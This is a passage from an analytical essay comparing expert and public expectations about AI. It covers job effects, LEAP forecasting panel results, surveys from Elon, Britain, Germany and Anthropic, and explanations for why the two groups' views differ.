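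Not all exposed occupations are shrinking, either. Pew's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that men's employment grew faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of that difference. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure alone predicts job losses, at least so far.

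Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced opportunities for some young people in exposed occupations, though the size of the effect is still uncertain. They don't show that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. Adults under 30 are also the group whose expectations worsened most between 2024 and 2026. They may have noticed how hard it has become to find a first job, but they would notice this whether AI or a weak economy was the cause.

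It is too early to tell from this evidence whether the public or the experts are right about the next 20 years. Pew's 2024 question covers the period to 2044, only about a tenth of which has passed. In late 2024, AI still assisted only a small share of US work hours, so even large effects on those hours would have been hard to see in total employment. Today's systems can do far more than those of 2024, and later ones will presumably do more still, so the small effects so far are a weak guide to future ones. New kinds of jobs may also take years to appear, so the early data could just as easily overstate the eventual job losses as understate them.

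Pew asked how AI will affect the number of jobs. A count of jobs in 2044 wouldn't be enough to answer that, because the total also depends on population, retirement, immigration and the state of the economy. Employment could grow over 20 years and still be lower than it would have been without AI.

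## Forecasts of AI progress by experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that can later be checked against what happened, unlike the answers to Pew's questions about the next 20 years. About once a month, it asks the same experts and members of the public five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three surveys, and the AI Index uses the same results to compare expert and public forecasts.

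### How LEAP collects a forecast

One question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. Forecasters saw an estimate of the current share (0.27%) and the rule for settling the question, which relies on financial reports from ride-hailing companies. If those reports aren't good enough, at least three outside experts will help decide.

For most questions about quantities, each person gives three numbers. The middle number is a best guess, and the true figure should be equally likely to fall above or below it. There should be a 25% chance that the true figure is below the low number and a 25% chance that it is above the high number. The Institute reports the weighted median of the middle numbers. For yes-or-no events, people give a probability instead.

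The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts expected 9% or less and a quarter expected 30% or more. Experts were also uncertain about their own forecasts, with a median low estimate of 9% and a median high estimate of 28%.

The Institute pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. A well-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they exaggerate and say 90%, their expected score worsens to 0.33. Ordinary polls don't penalize exaggeration. The prizes probably have much less effect on forecasts for 2040, since nobody can score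 those for many years.

### Who the forecasters are

| Group | People | How the Institute found them | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 339 | Leading researchers, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests | $83 | 90 minutes |
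| Public | About 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the Institute's earlier online studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

LEAP's experts are more senior than Pew's, 40% of whom were students. The Institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and contributors to leading AI models. It recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Stanford HAI, which publishes the Index, and related groups are among the most common employers of the policy specialists.

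About 280 of the about 4,000 people on the Institute's lists for the four fields completed a survey, or 7%. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of the people on the lists. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the lists but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed.

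The public group is harder to trust as a representative sample of Americans, because its members come from an opt-in platform and most had already worked on Institute projects lasting several weeks. The Institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, and weighted the whole group to match the US population.

LEAP's public panel is probably more enthusiastic about AI than most Americans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's 2024 survey. The experts in the two studies were almost equally positive, at 57.5% and 56%. Different answer options may explain part of the public's 25-point difference. The panel may also expect faster progress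 than most Americans do. If so, the gaps between experts and the public reported below are smaller than the real ones.

### The main forecasts

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. The remaining 9% showed no statistically significant difference. Stanford HAI misread the 71% as the share of forecasts with slower public expectations among only those where the groups disagreed. That share is about 77% (48 of 62).

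The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because each date and each of a person's three numbers counts separately. They are therefore much weaker evidence than forecasts on 68 unrelated questions would be. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a good deal. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

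The table gives the median forecasts on some of the main questions.

| Forecast | Starting level shown to forecasters | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide, 2030 | $130 billion | $260 billion | $183 billion |
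| US electricity used for AI, 2030 | 1% | 7% | Similar |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily, end of 2040 | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 0% | 25% | 15% |

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished math problems, many of which take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The electricity forecasts are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which describes the forecasts of experts and the public as similar for every date. Stanford HAI lists electricity among the questions where the public expected more than experts did, but the difference must be slight.

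The public also expected large changes, and it looks skeptical only in comparison with the experts. It forecast that driverless rides would rise to more than 40 times the starting level and AI-assisted work to five times the level respondents saw.

Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases and showed less progress in 26%. They disagreed with the experts on driverless cars, which the median superforecaster expected to provide only 8% of rides in 2030, below the public's 12%. They expected more progress on drugs, with AI accounting for 45% of new sales by 2040.

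Experts' forecasts differed little by field of work. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that people in the AI industry forecast fast progress because they profit from it. The groups are small, though, and only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of such companies have predicted much faster progress than the panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

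### Where the public expected more progress

The public expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6%, but its forecast for 2040 was well below theirs. One possible reason is that experts know a drug typically takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, which leaves little time for change by 2027 but plenty by 2040.

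The public also expected AI to overcome more of its weaknesses than experts did. The median expert predicted that about half of LEAP's experts would still see poor generalization and trouble with the physical world as serious limitations in 2030, and that 55% would say the same of AI's difficulty judging its own thinking. The public's median forecasts were between 25% and 35% for every limitation. Members of the public may have had less basis for telling these problems apart, since they gave nearly the same answer for each.

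A third exception concerns "rapid progress", a scenario in which AI matches or beats the best people in most fields by the end of 2030 and can, for example, write a prizewinning novel or finish years of research in days or weeks. The public's average was 26% and the experts' 23%. Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chance of rapid progress, but forecasters had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid". The three-point gap is therefore a difference in expected votes, and is weak evidence of which group thinks rapid progress more likely. The Institute has since changed its wording after criticism.

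### The 80% error and the forecast for AI at work

The LEAP data confirm that the 80% in Stanford's April highlight should have been 18%. The experts' median forecasts for earlier dates were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. About nine in ten experts gave a figure of 40% or less, so hardly any can have said 80%. The chapter's main text already put experts only 8.2 points above the public's 10% for 2030 in April. The mistake widened the gap between experts and the public from 8 points to 70, which is larger than any gap in Pew's survey.

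Even the correct figures depend on a starting estimate that has since changed. Forecasters saw an estimate that AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, taken from an early version of the study by Bick and colleagues. The study's revised range has a midpoint of 4.1%, and the Institute will resolve the question using the midpoint of a later edition if there is one. By the revised estimate, AI already assisted about 4% of work hours in November 2024, before experts forecast that level for the end of 2025. The expected rise to 18% would also be a little over fourfold instead of ninefold.

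It is also unclear how well the measure captures AI's effect on work. One forecaster asked whether a five-hour legal brief written in 30 minutes with AI would count as five hours of assisted work or half an hour. If it counts as half an hour, better AI could lower the figure. If AI takes over a job completely, that job's hours disappear from the count. A low number in 2030 could therefore mean that few people use AI, or that it works very quickly.

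### Forecasts tested against events

The clearest test so far is in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Institute asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Only one had been solved when the survey took place. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

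The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the six remaining problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, more than a year before the earliest deadline. Forecasters who gave low odds had argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that AI could not supply, and one quoted the president of the Clay Institute as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Many optimists pointed to Google DeepMind's work on a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equation, though at least one picked out the Riemann hypothesis as well suited to AI.

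The answer for 2027 could still be "no" under the Institute's rules, which require a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI found the solution or that its human authors testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Clay can't award the $1 million prize before late 2028 because it must wait at least two years after publication. But the forecasting question requires only a report of a solution, which could come sooner.

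The proof is only weak evidence that the public forecast better than the experts. Stanford HAI notes that the public gave AI a higher chance than experts did of solving one of the problems by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute says that experts, superforecasters and the public made largely similar forecasts for all three dates. The optimists within each group made the better forecasts. A tenth of the experts gave AI at least a 44.5% chance by 2027, while a quarter gave it 3% or less.

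One surprise doesn't prove that the experts forecast badly, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but there have been others. The median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 31%, and the median member of the public predicted 27%. A Google model had already reached 29% that August. Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to AI's current mathematical ability, and the public's forecast of 50% for 2030 looks very cautious after the Riemann proof, though writing a proof is a different task from answering a fixed set of problems.

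Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In LEAP, experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to engage with AI in 2030, and the public expected about 21%. The preprint figures make these forecasts look low, but they aren't a direct test, because the forecasts cover other fields and count AI terms in abstracts.

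METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the tasks take humans. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. From a starting level of 1.5 hours, experts forecast a rise to 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's year-end forecast.

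The same forecasters predicted when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found in November that its time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would rise from the Mythos result to eight hours by about October 2026. This estimate is rough because METR's newer figures are for 50% success and include harder tasks. Even so, the public's median forecast now looks at least a decade too late.

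Murphy and colleagues report that in a tournament the Institute held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, experts and superforecasters also significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025.

The public's forecasts of AI's technical ability have mostly been further from the results than the experts' forecasts. These tests only cover what AI can do, however. People may adopt AI more slowly than it improves, so the public could still turn out to be right about work hours or driverless cars.

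### AI companions

Forecasts about companionship are harder to assess because estimates of current use depend heavily on who runs the poll. Experts expected 10% of US adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day by the end of 2027, rising to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. The starting level of 6% came from a July 2025 AP-NORC poll, in which 16% of adults said they had ever used AI this way. A rise of four percentage points in the two and a half years from that poll to the end of 2027 seems quite possible.

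Pew found that only 4% of people ever use chatbots for companionship, which is lower than AP-NORC's figure for daily use. AP-NORC didn't define companionship, so people who chat casually with a bot may have been counted. The Institute's rule covers emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships as well as companionship. It allows any credible national poll from the previous 12 months, and if several exist, the Institute will use the most recent reliable one. The experts' 10% could therefore look about right against a poll like AP-NORC's and far too high against one like Pew's, even if Americans behaved the same way in both cases.

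Americans don't seem eager for AI companions. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, described by Stanford HAI, 52% of people worldwide were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship, but the United States had the largest share who were not excited at all, at 36%. Use could still reach the 30% that experts forecast, because that would take only a minority of enthusiasts, and some people may come to rely on a chatbot for support without having looked forward to it.

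### The 2026 update on timelines

In its April and May 2026 survey, the Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when they would agree was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

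The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance lowers the 2050 figure to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and the experts' 25% chance by 2039 to 20%. Both results are approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

The strict definition probably explains some of the late dates. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but fell short in one other office job would not qualify. Most of the panel would also have to agree that a system had met the definition. AI could transform much work well before then.

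The update also repeated a 2025 question asking forecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as social media, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Unlike the single Pew survey behind the April headlines, these results show the divide widening slightly, at least in expectations of how much AI will matter.

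### Anthropic's survey of its staff

People who build the most advanced AI may expect even faster progress than LEAP's experts. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

The 91% figure comes from respondents at one company, Anthropic. Employees who strongly expect fast progress may have been more likely to join the company and to answer the survey. Employees also benefit financially if others share their expectations. But they may have used models that nobody outside the company has seen, so their optimism could reflect better information. The survey can't show how much each of these factors contributed to the result.

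There is also no obvious way to score the answers. People can disagree about which discoveries are Nobel-level, and AI might be "capable" of one for years before it makes one. Anthropic polled both groups in August 2026, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but many people would consider that proof equivalent, and they could reasonably say that the 91% were already right four years before the deadline.

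The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the 52-point gap seems to come mostly from different expectations about the pace of progress. Members of the public in LEAP also usually expected slower progress than the experts did, although both groups saw the same starting levels on every question.

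## Other comparisons of experts and the public, and explanations of the gap

Besides Pew's and LEAP's, the AI Index has a third comparison of experts with the public, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University. The center asked both groups how AI would change twelve human traits, such as curiosity, empathy and mental well-being, by 2035. Researchers in Britain and Germany have asked both groups other questions. Experts were more hopeful on average in all three studies, but each team chose its experts differently, and the two groups hardly differ on some subjects.

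### Elon University's twelve human traits

The public half of the Elon study is a probability survey. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), the polling company SSRS questioned 1,005 US adults on 17–20 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

The expert half is much less rigorous, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* calls it "nonscientific". The Center wrote to more than 2,000 people it had identified in earlier studies and encouraged them to forward the survey link. It had listed some of them because they made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. Between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, 301 people responded, and about 250 to 260 answered each question. The respondents included computer scientists, but also philosophers, lawyers, consultants and professional futurists,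 many of whom would probably not have qualified for Pew's survey.

It is unclear which larger group these 301 people represent. The Center started with people it already knew, and anyone could have received the link from a friend. The Center also invited respondents to write a long essay on how AI would change being human, which probably appealed most to people with strong views.

The table gives the shares who expected mostly negative or mostly positive change. Everyone else expected equal amounts of both, expected little change or didn't know.

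| Trait | Public: negative | Experts: negative | Public: positive | Experts: positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 30% | 16% | 40% |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | 53% | 36% | 10% | 27% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 30% | 17% | 39% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 29% | 24% | 42% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 50% | 9% | 14% |
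| Ability to act independently | 49% | 44% | 11% | 29% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 49% | 45% | 8% | 12% |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 53% | 50% | 14% | 21% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 39% | 9% | 18% |
| Mental well-being | 42% | 45% | 12% | 14% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 48% | 17% | 16% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41% | 48% | 9% | 10% |

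Stanford HAI got two of these comparisons wrong in the text of its April chapter, although its chart has them right. In the text, 51% of the public and 34% of experts expect harm to social and emotional intelligence, but the Center's figures are 55% and 50%. For mental well-being, the text gives 55% and 53% instead of 42% and 45%. The first mistake matters more because it turns a 5-point gap into a 17-point one. With about 255 experts, chance could move their figure by 6 points even if they were a random sample, so the Elon data show no clear disagreement about social and emotional intelligence.

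The groups disagreed most about thinking. On decision-making, more experts expected improvement than decline, while the public expected decline by three to one. The hopeful experts thought AI could take over minor tasks and leave people more attention for important ones, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025). Other experts feared that people would stop thinking for themselves. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 56% had a similar fear of becoming mentally dependent on AI.

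On feelings and relationships, the experts were about as pessimistic as the public. Averaged over all twelve traits, 46.5% of the public and 41.2% of the experts expected mostly negative change, a much smaller gap than most in Pew's survey. Elon's broader mix of experts may be one reason, since a psychologist or a philosopher has less cause than an AI researcher to be enthusiastic about the technology.

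The Center also asked whether AI would change "the essence of being human" for better or worse. About a quarter of each group expected change mostly for the worse (25% of the public, 23% of experts), and fewer expected it mostly for the better (9% and 16%). Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) describes the two questionnaires as identical, but on this question it asked experts about "AI and related technologies" and the public only about large language models. The surveys were also six months apart.

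### Practitioners and the public on language technology

Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, a British study from November 2026, found a far wider gap. It compared 76 practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin collected answers in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for finding survey participants. Most respondents lived in Europe.

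| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's present impact on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| AI's future impact on society will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
| Companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted work without consent | 31% | 4% |
| Strongly reject the idea that AI can be creative | 32% | 74% |

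The survey's absolute levels are not believable as estimates for Europeans or any other group. Even in a 2026 Pew survey that found Americans pessimistic, only 40% expected AI to harm society. People who volunteer for a survey about AI on Reddit may have unusually strong feelings about it, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. The practitioners were also much more pessimistic than Pew's experts, 56% of whom expected AI to be good for the United States. With only 76 practitioners, chance could move their figures by about 11 points, which is too little to explain a 37-point gap, but how respondents were recruited might explain some of it.

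Practitioners and the public ranked AI's effects on different areas of society in much the same order. Both were most negative about its effect on the reliability of information, which also worried the experts and the public in Pew's surveys. Most practitioners (64%) also opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 90% of the public.

### Risks and benefits in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked more detailed questions. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each respondent rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value. The public sample was 1,100 Germans from a commercial panel. The 119 experts were academics the team reached through its own contacts and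 published email addresses. About two-thirds lived in Germany.

On scales from −100 to +100, experts rated the average statement as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Experts were roughly neutral on overall value (−4), while the public was negative (−20).

These averages depend heavily on which statements the team chose. The individual statements are more informative, though only about 25 experts rated each one.

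| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 3 | −34 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | 50 | 4 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | −78 | −40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The gap between experts and the public varied by topic in ways a single number would not show. The public thought loss of control was far more likely than the experts did, but both groups thought it would be bad. Both also thought AI was fairly likely to divide society, but the experts viewed this more negatively. (The text of the paper has the two groups the wrong way round.) The public was slightly more confident than the experts that self-driving cars would come, but much less pleased about it.

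### Whether more information would close the gap

Many researchers have assumed that people are wary of a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it would reassure them. Social scientists call this the knowledge deficit model. Loakman and Lin partly accept it. They argue that the public needs to be better informed, but they also want practitioners to listen more to people outside the industry. A companion paper on the German public, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests that teaching people about AI may help with the risks they perceive.

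Some evidence supports them. Studies reviewed by Brauner and colleagues found that computer science students and people more familiar with AI trust it more. Experience with AI at work also differs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic survey with the forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries, asked how much time AI saves on tasks it suits. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

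A Korean summary of that survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also gives the researchers' interpretation that the two groups have had different experiences of AI but don't seem to hold different theories of the labor market. If so, showing people what the best systems can do would bring their expectations closer to the staff's.

Skeptics who learn how capable AI has become won't necessarily grow more optimistic about it, and may go from thinking it useless to thinking it dangerous. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) similarly reports that Claude users whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing jobs to it.

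Differences within the American public also suggest that information alone would do little to narrow the gap. If everyone answered Pew's February 2026 question the way people who had heard a lot about AI did, the share expecting AI to be good for society would rise by only 4 points.

Young people's views are even harder to explain with the deficit model. According to Stanford HAI, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose between 2022 and 2025 by 29 percentage points among those aged 18 to 29 and by 13 points among those aged 65 and older. Yet concern has also risen most among young adults.

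More educated people aren't reliably less worried about AI either. In Elon University's survey, more educated adults were more likely to expect AI to harm human abilities. Lee Rainie, director of Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, called this a surprise because graduates are usually the enthusiasts for new technology. The Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025) reports his guess that they fear for white-collar jobs or for society's well-being, though the survey had no question about their reasons. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who didn't, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

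This evidence doesn't settle whether understanding AI explains the gap. Having heard a lot about AI isn't the same as understanding it, and informed people may differ from uninformed people in other ways. A proper test would be to explain AI to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone the same questions. The explanation would have to cover more than the benefits, or the experiment would only measure persuasion.

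Research on older technologies also suggests that knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2007 study of nanotechnology by Siegrist and colleagues, in which 375 laypeople saw more risk than 46 experts did, and differences in knowledge did not fully account for this. In research on nuclear waste, attitudes and moral values mattered more than knowledge. Experts aren't always less worried than the public. Health experts tend to worry more about smoking and obesity, and experts and the public often agree about hurricanes in places that hurricanes hit. People may judge a risk more as experts do when they have lived with it. If so, the gap over AI could narrow as its effects become familiar, whether they are good or bad.

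### Money, personal gain and distrust

Earning a living from AI might also make experts more optimistic, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. In Pew's survey, experts at companies were only slightly more hopeful about AI's effect on the country than experts at universities.

Professional interest seems to have a stronger effect on answers about the industry's own conduct. Pew's company experts were much less likely than its university experts to doubt that companies would act responsibly. In Loakman and Lin's study, practitioners were almost eight times as likely as the public to accept training on copyrighted work without consent. Loakman and Lin point out that quicker research can benefit practitioners' careers. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to get permission from every copyright holder.

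AI careers also attract people who already liked the idea of AI. This would make both academics and company employees more optimistic than the public, even if money had no influence on their views.

Expected personal gain could explain more of the gap than salaries do. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally. People who expect to benefit may assume the country will too. Pew hasn't published how answers about personal benefit overlap with answers about the country, but the totals limit how much of the gap expected personal gain could explain.

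Suppose that every member of the public who was positive about AI's effect on the country (17%) was also among the 24% who expected to gain personally. Then about 71% (17/24) of those who expected to gain were positive about its effect on the country. If the same were true of the experts, 76% of whom expected to gain, about 54% of them (0.76 × 71%) would be positive, close to the 56% that Pew found. Expecting to gain personally would then explain nearly the whole gap between experts and the public.

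That is the most favorable assumption possible. If only half of the public's optimists expected to gain, the same calculation puts the experts at about 30%, which explains 13 points of a 39-point gap. Optimism could also lead people to expect a personal gain, since someone who already thinks AI is wonderful will probably expect to benefit from it. Still, many experts answered the two questions differently. Pew Research Center found that 64% of female experts expected to benefit personally, while only 36% expected AI to be good for the country.

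Distrust of companies and government is another common explanation. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and argue that support for AI depends on people's relationships with institutions as well as on what they know. Trust in a hospital, for example, can carry over to the AI it uses. The idea is plausible, though they searched partly for studies of "trust" and so were likely to find a lot about it.

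Distrust of AI companies does not easily explain the gap between experts and the public, though. Pew's university experts distrusted the companies as much as the public did but were more than three times as likely to expect good results for the country. Distrust could still matter more to people with less protection from the companies' decisions. A professor with a secure job can distrust AI companies and still expect to do well, while a call-center worker may not be able to.

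### Different values or different people

If experts simply cared less about risk, they could look at the same facts as everyone else and be happier with them. Brauner and colleagues tested this by fitting an equation to each group's ratings:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

A 10-point increase in perceived risk lowers the overall value by about 2 points for experts and 3.6 points for the public. Experts therefore give less weight to risk than the public does, which Brauner and colleagues report as one of their main findings.

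But the different weights don't explain why the experts were more positive on average. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit into the public's equation gives −3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3, or about 0, which is slightly above the experts' own average of −4 and far above the public's −20. By this calculation, the German public would be at least as positive about AI as the experts if it saw the same risks and benefits.

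The ratings of risk and benefit depend partly on people's circumstances and values. Respondents rated the risk to themselves, and an AI researcher may be safer than a clerk. Whether something is "useful" also depends on what a person wants. The statement about jobs is the clearest example. Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and rated the personal risk about the same (46 against 49). But experts were neutral about this outcome, while the public was strongly negative. Ignorance of what is coming can't explain that difference. The experts may care less about jobs, or they may expect something good to follow, such as better jobs or shorter hours.

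The makeup of the expert group also explains part of the gap. The shortage of women among Pew's experts accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap on AI's effect on the country. Income probably contributes too, since richer Americans are much more hopeful about AI in healthcare, although 40% of Pew's experts were students, not all of whom would have been rich. Education may narrow the gap, if Elon's finding holds more widely.

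Male and female experts also differ from each other in ways that are hard to attribute to knowledge, since both groups had published or spoken on AI. One possible reason is how well they think the technology serves people like them. Pew Research Center found that 75% of experts thought AI's designers took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, while 44% thought the same of women's perspectives.

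No single explanation fits all the evidence. Differences in experience with AI seem to best explain why experts and the public expect different amounts of progress, but people's own prospects and values probably matter more for whether they welcome that progress.

### When experts deserve deference

To answer Pew's question about how people do their jobs, a person has to guess what AI will be able to do, how employers will use it and how that will affect workers, and then decide whether the result is good. AI researchers are experts on the first part, economists and managers know more about the next two, and no profession has special authority on the last.

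The public has good reason to listen to AI researchers about what AI will be able to do. LEAP's experts underestimated recent progress, but mostly by less than the public did. However, Brauner and colleagues cite research showing that experts forecast complex developments only slightly better than other people. A forecast also deserves less weight when the forecaster profits from being believed, although agreement from forecasters with no such interest makes it more credible.

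AI experts aren't experts on everything AI affects. A teacher may know better than a programmer how chatbots affect children's curiosity. Even on whether AI systems could have experiences, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, recommends also asking philosophers of mind and neuroscientists, who have theories that technical researchers may lack.

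Technical expertise can't settle whether AI's gains and losses are shared fairly. Suppose AI makes 90 workers in a town $2,000 a year richer and costs another 10 workers $10,000 a year each. An economist can calculate that the town is $80,000 a year better off. Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much the losses of a few should count against the gains of many, and on whether anyone compensates the losers. An AI researcher's opinion on whether the outcome is good counts for no more than a cashier's. Similarly, in copyright disputes, practitioners can explain how much worse a model would be without certain books, but they can't settle whether its makers owe the writers a say in how those books are used.

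Facts and values may be hard to separate, since people often reject a technology because of a factual mistake. In those cases, expert evidence should change their minds. Someone who opposes AI in hospitals only because they think it misses most cancers should reconsider if it doesn't. But a patient who knows how accurate the system is may still want a human doctor, and that preference isn't a mistake an expert could correct.

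Americans' trust in experts seems to depend on the experts' interests. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 people, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 15% trusted AI companies, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Fewer than half trusted even the independent experts with these decisions, which is reasonable because people can believe experts' predictions about AI and still want a say in what is done with it.

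## Nervousness and optimism about AI across countries

The AI Index's two best-known global figures, that 52% of people are nervous about AI and 59% see more benefits than drawbacks in it, come from Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The samples ranged from about 500 people in each of 18 countries, including Indonesia and Sweden, to about 2,200 in India. Each global figure is a simple average of the country results, so Singapore counts as much as India.

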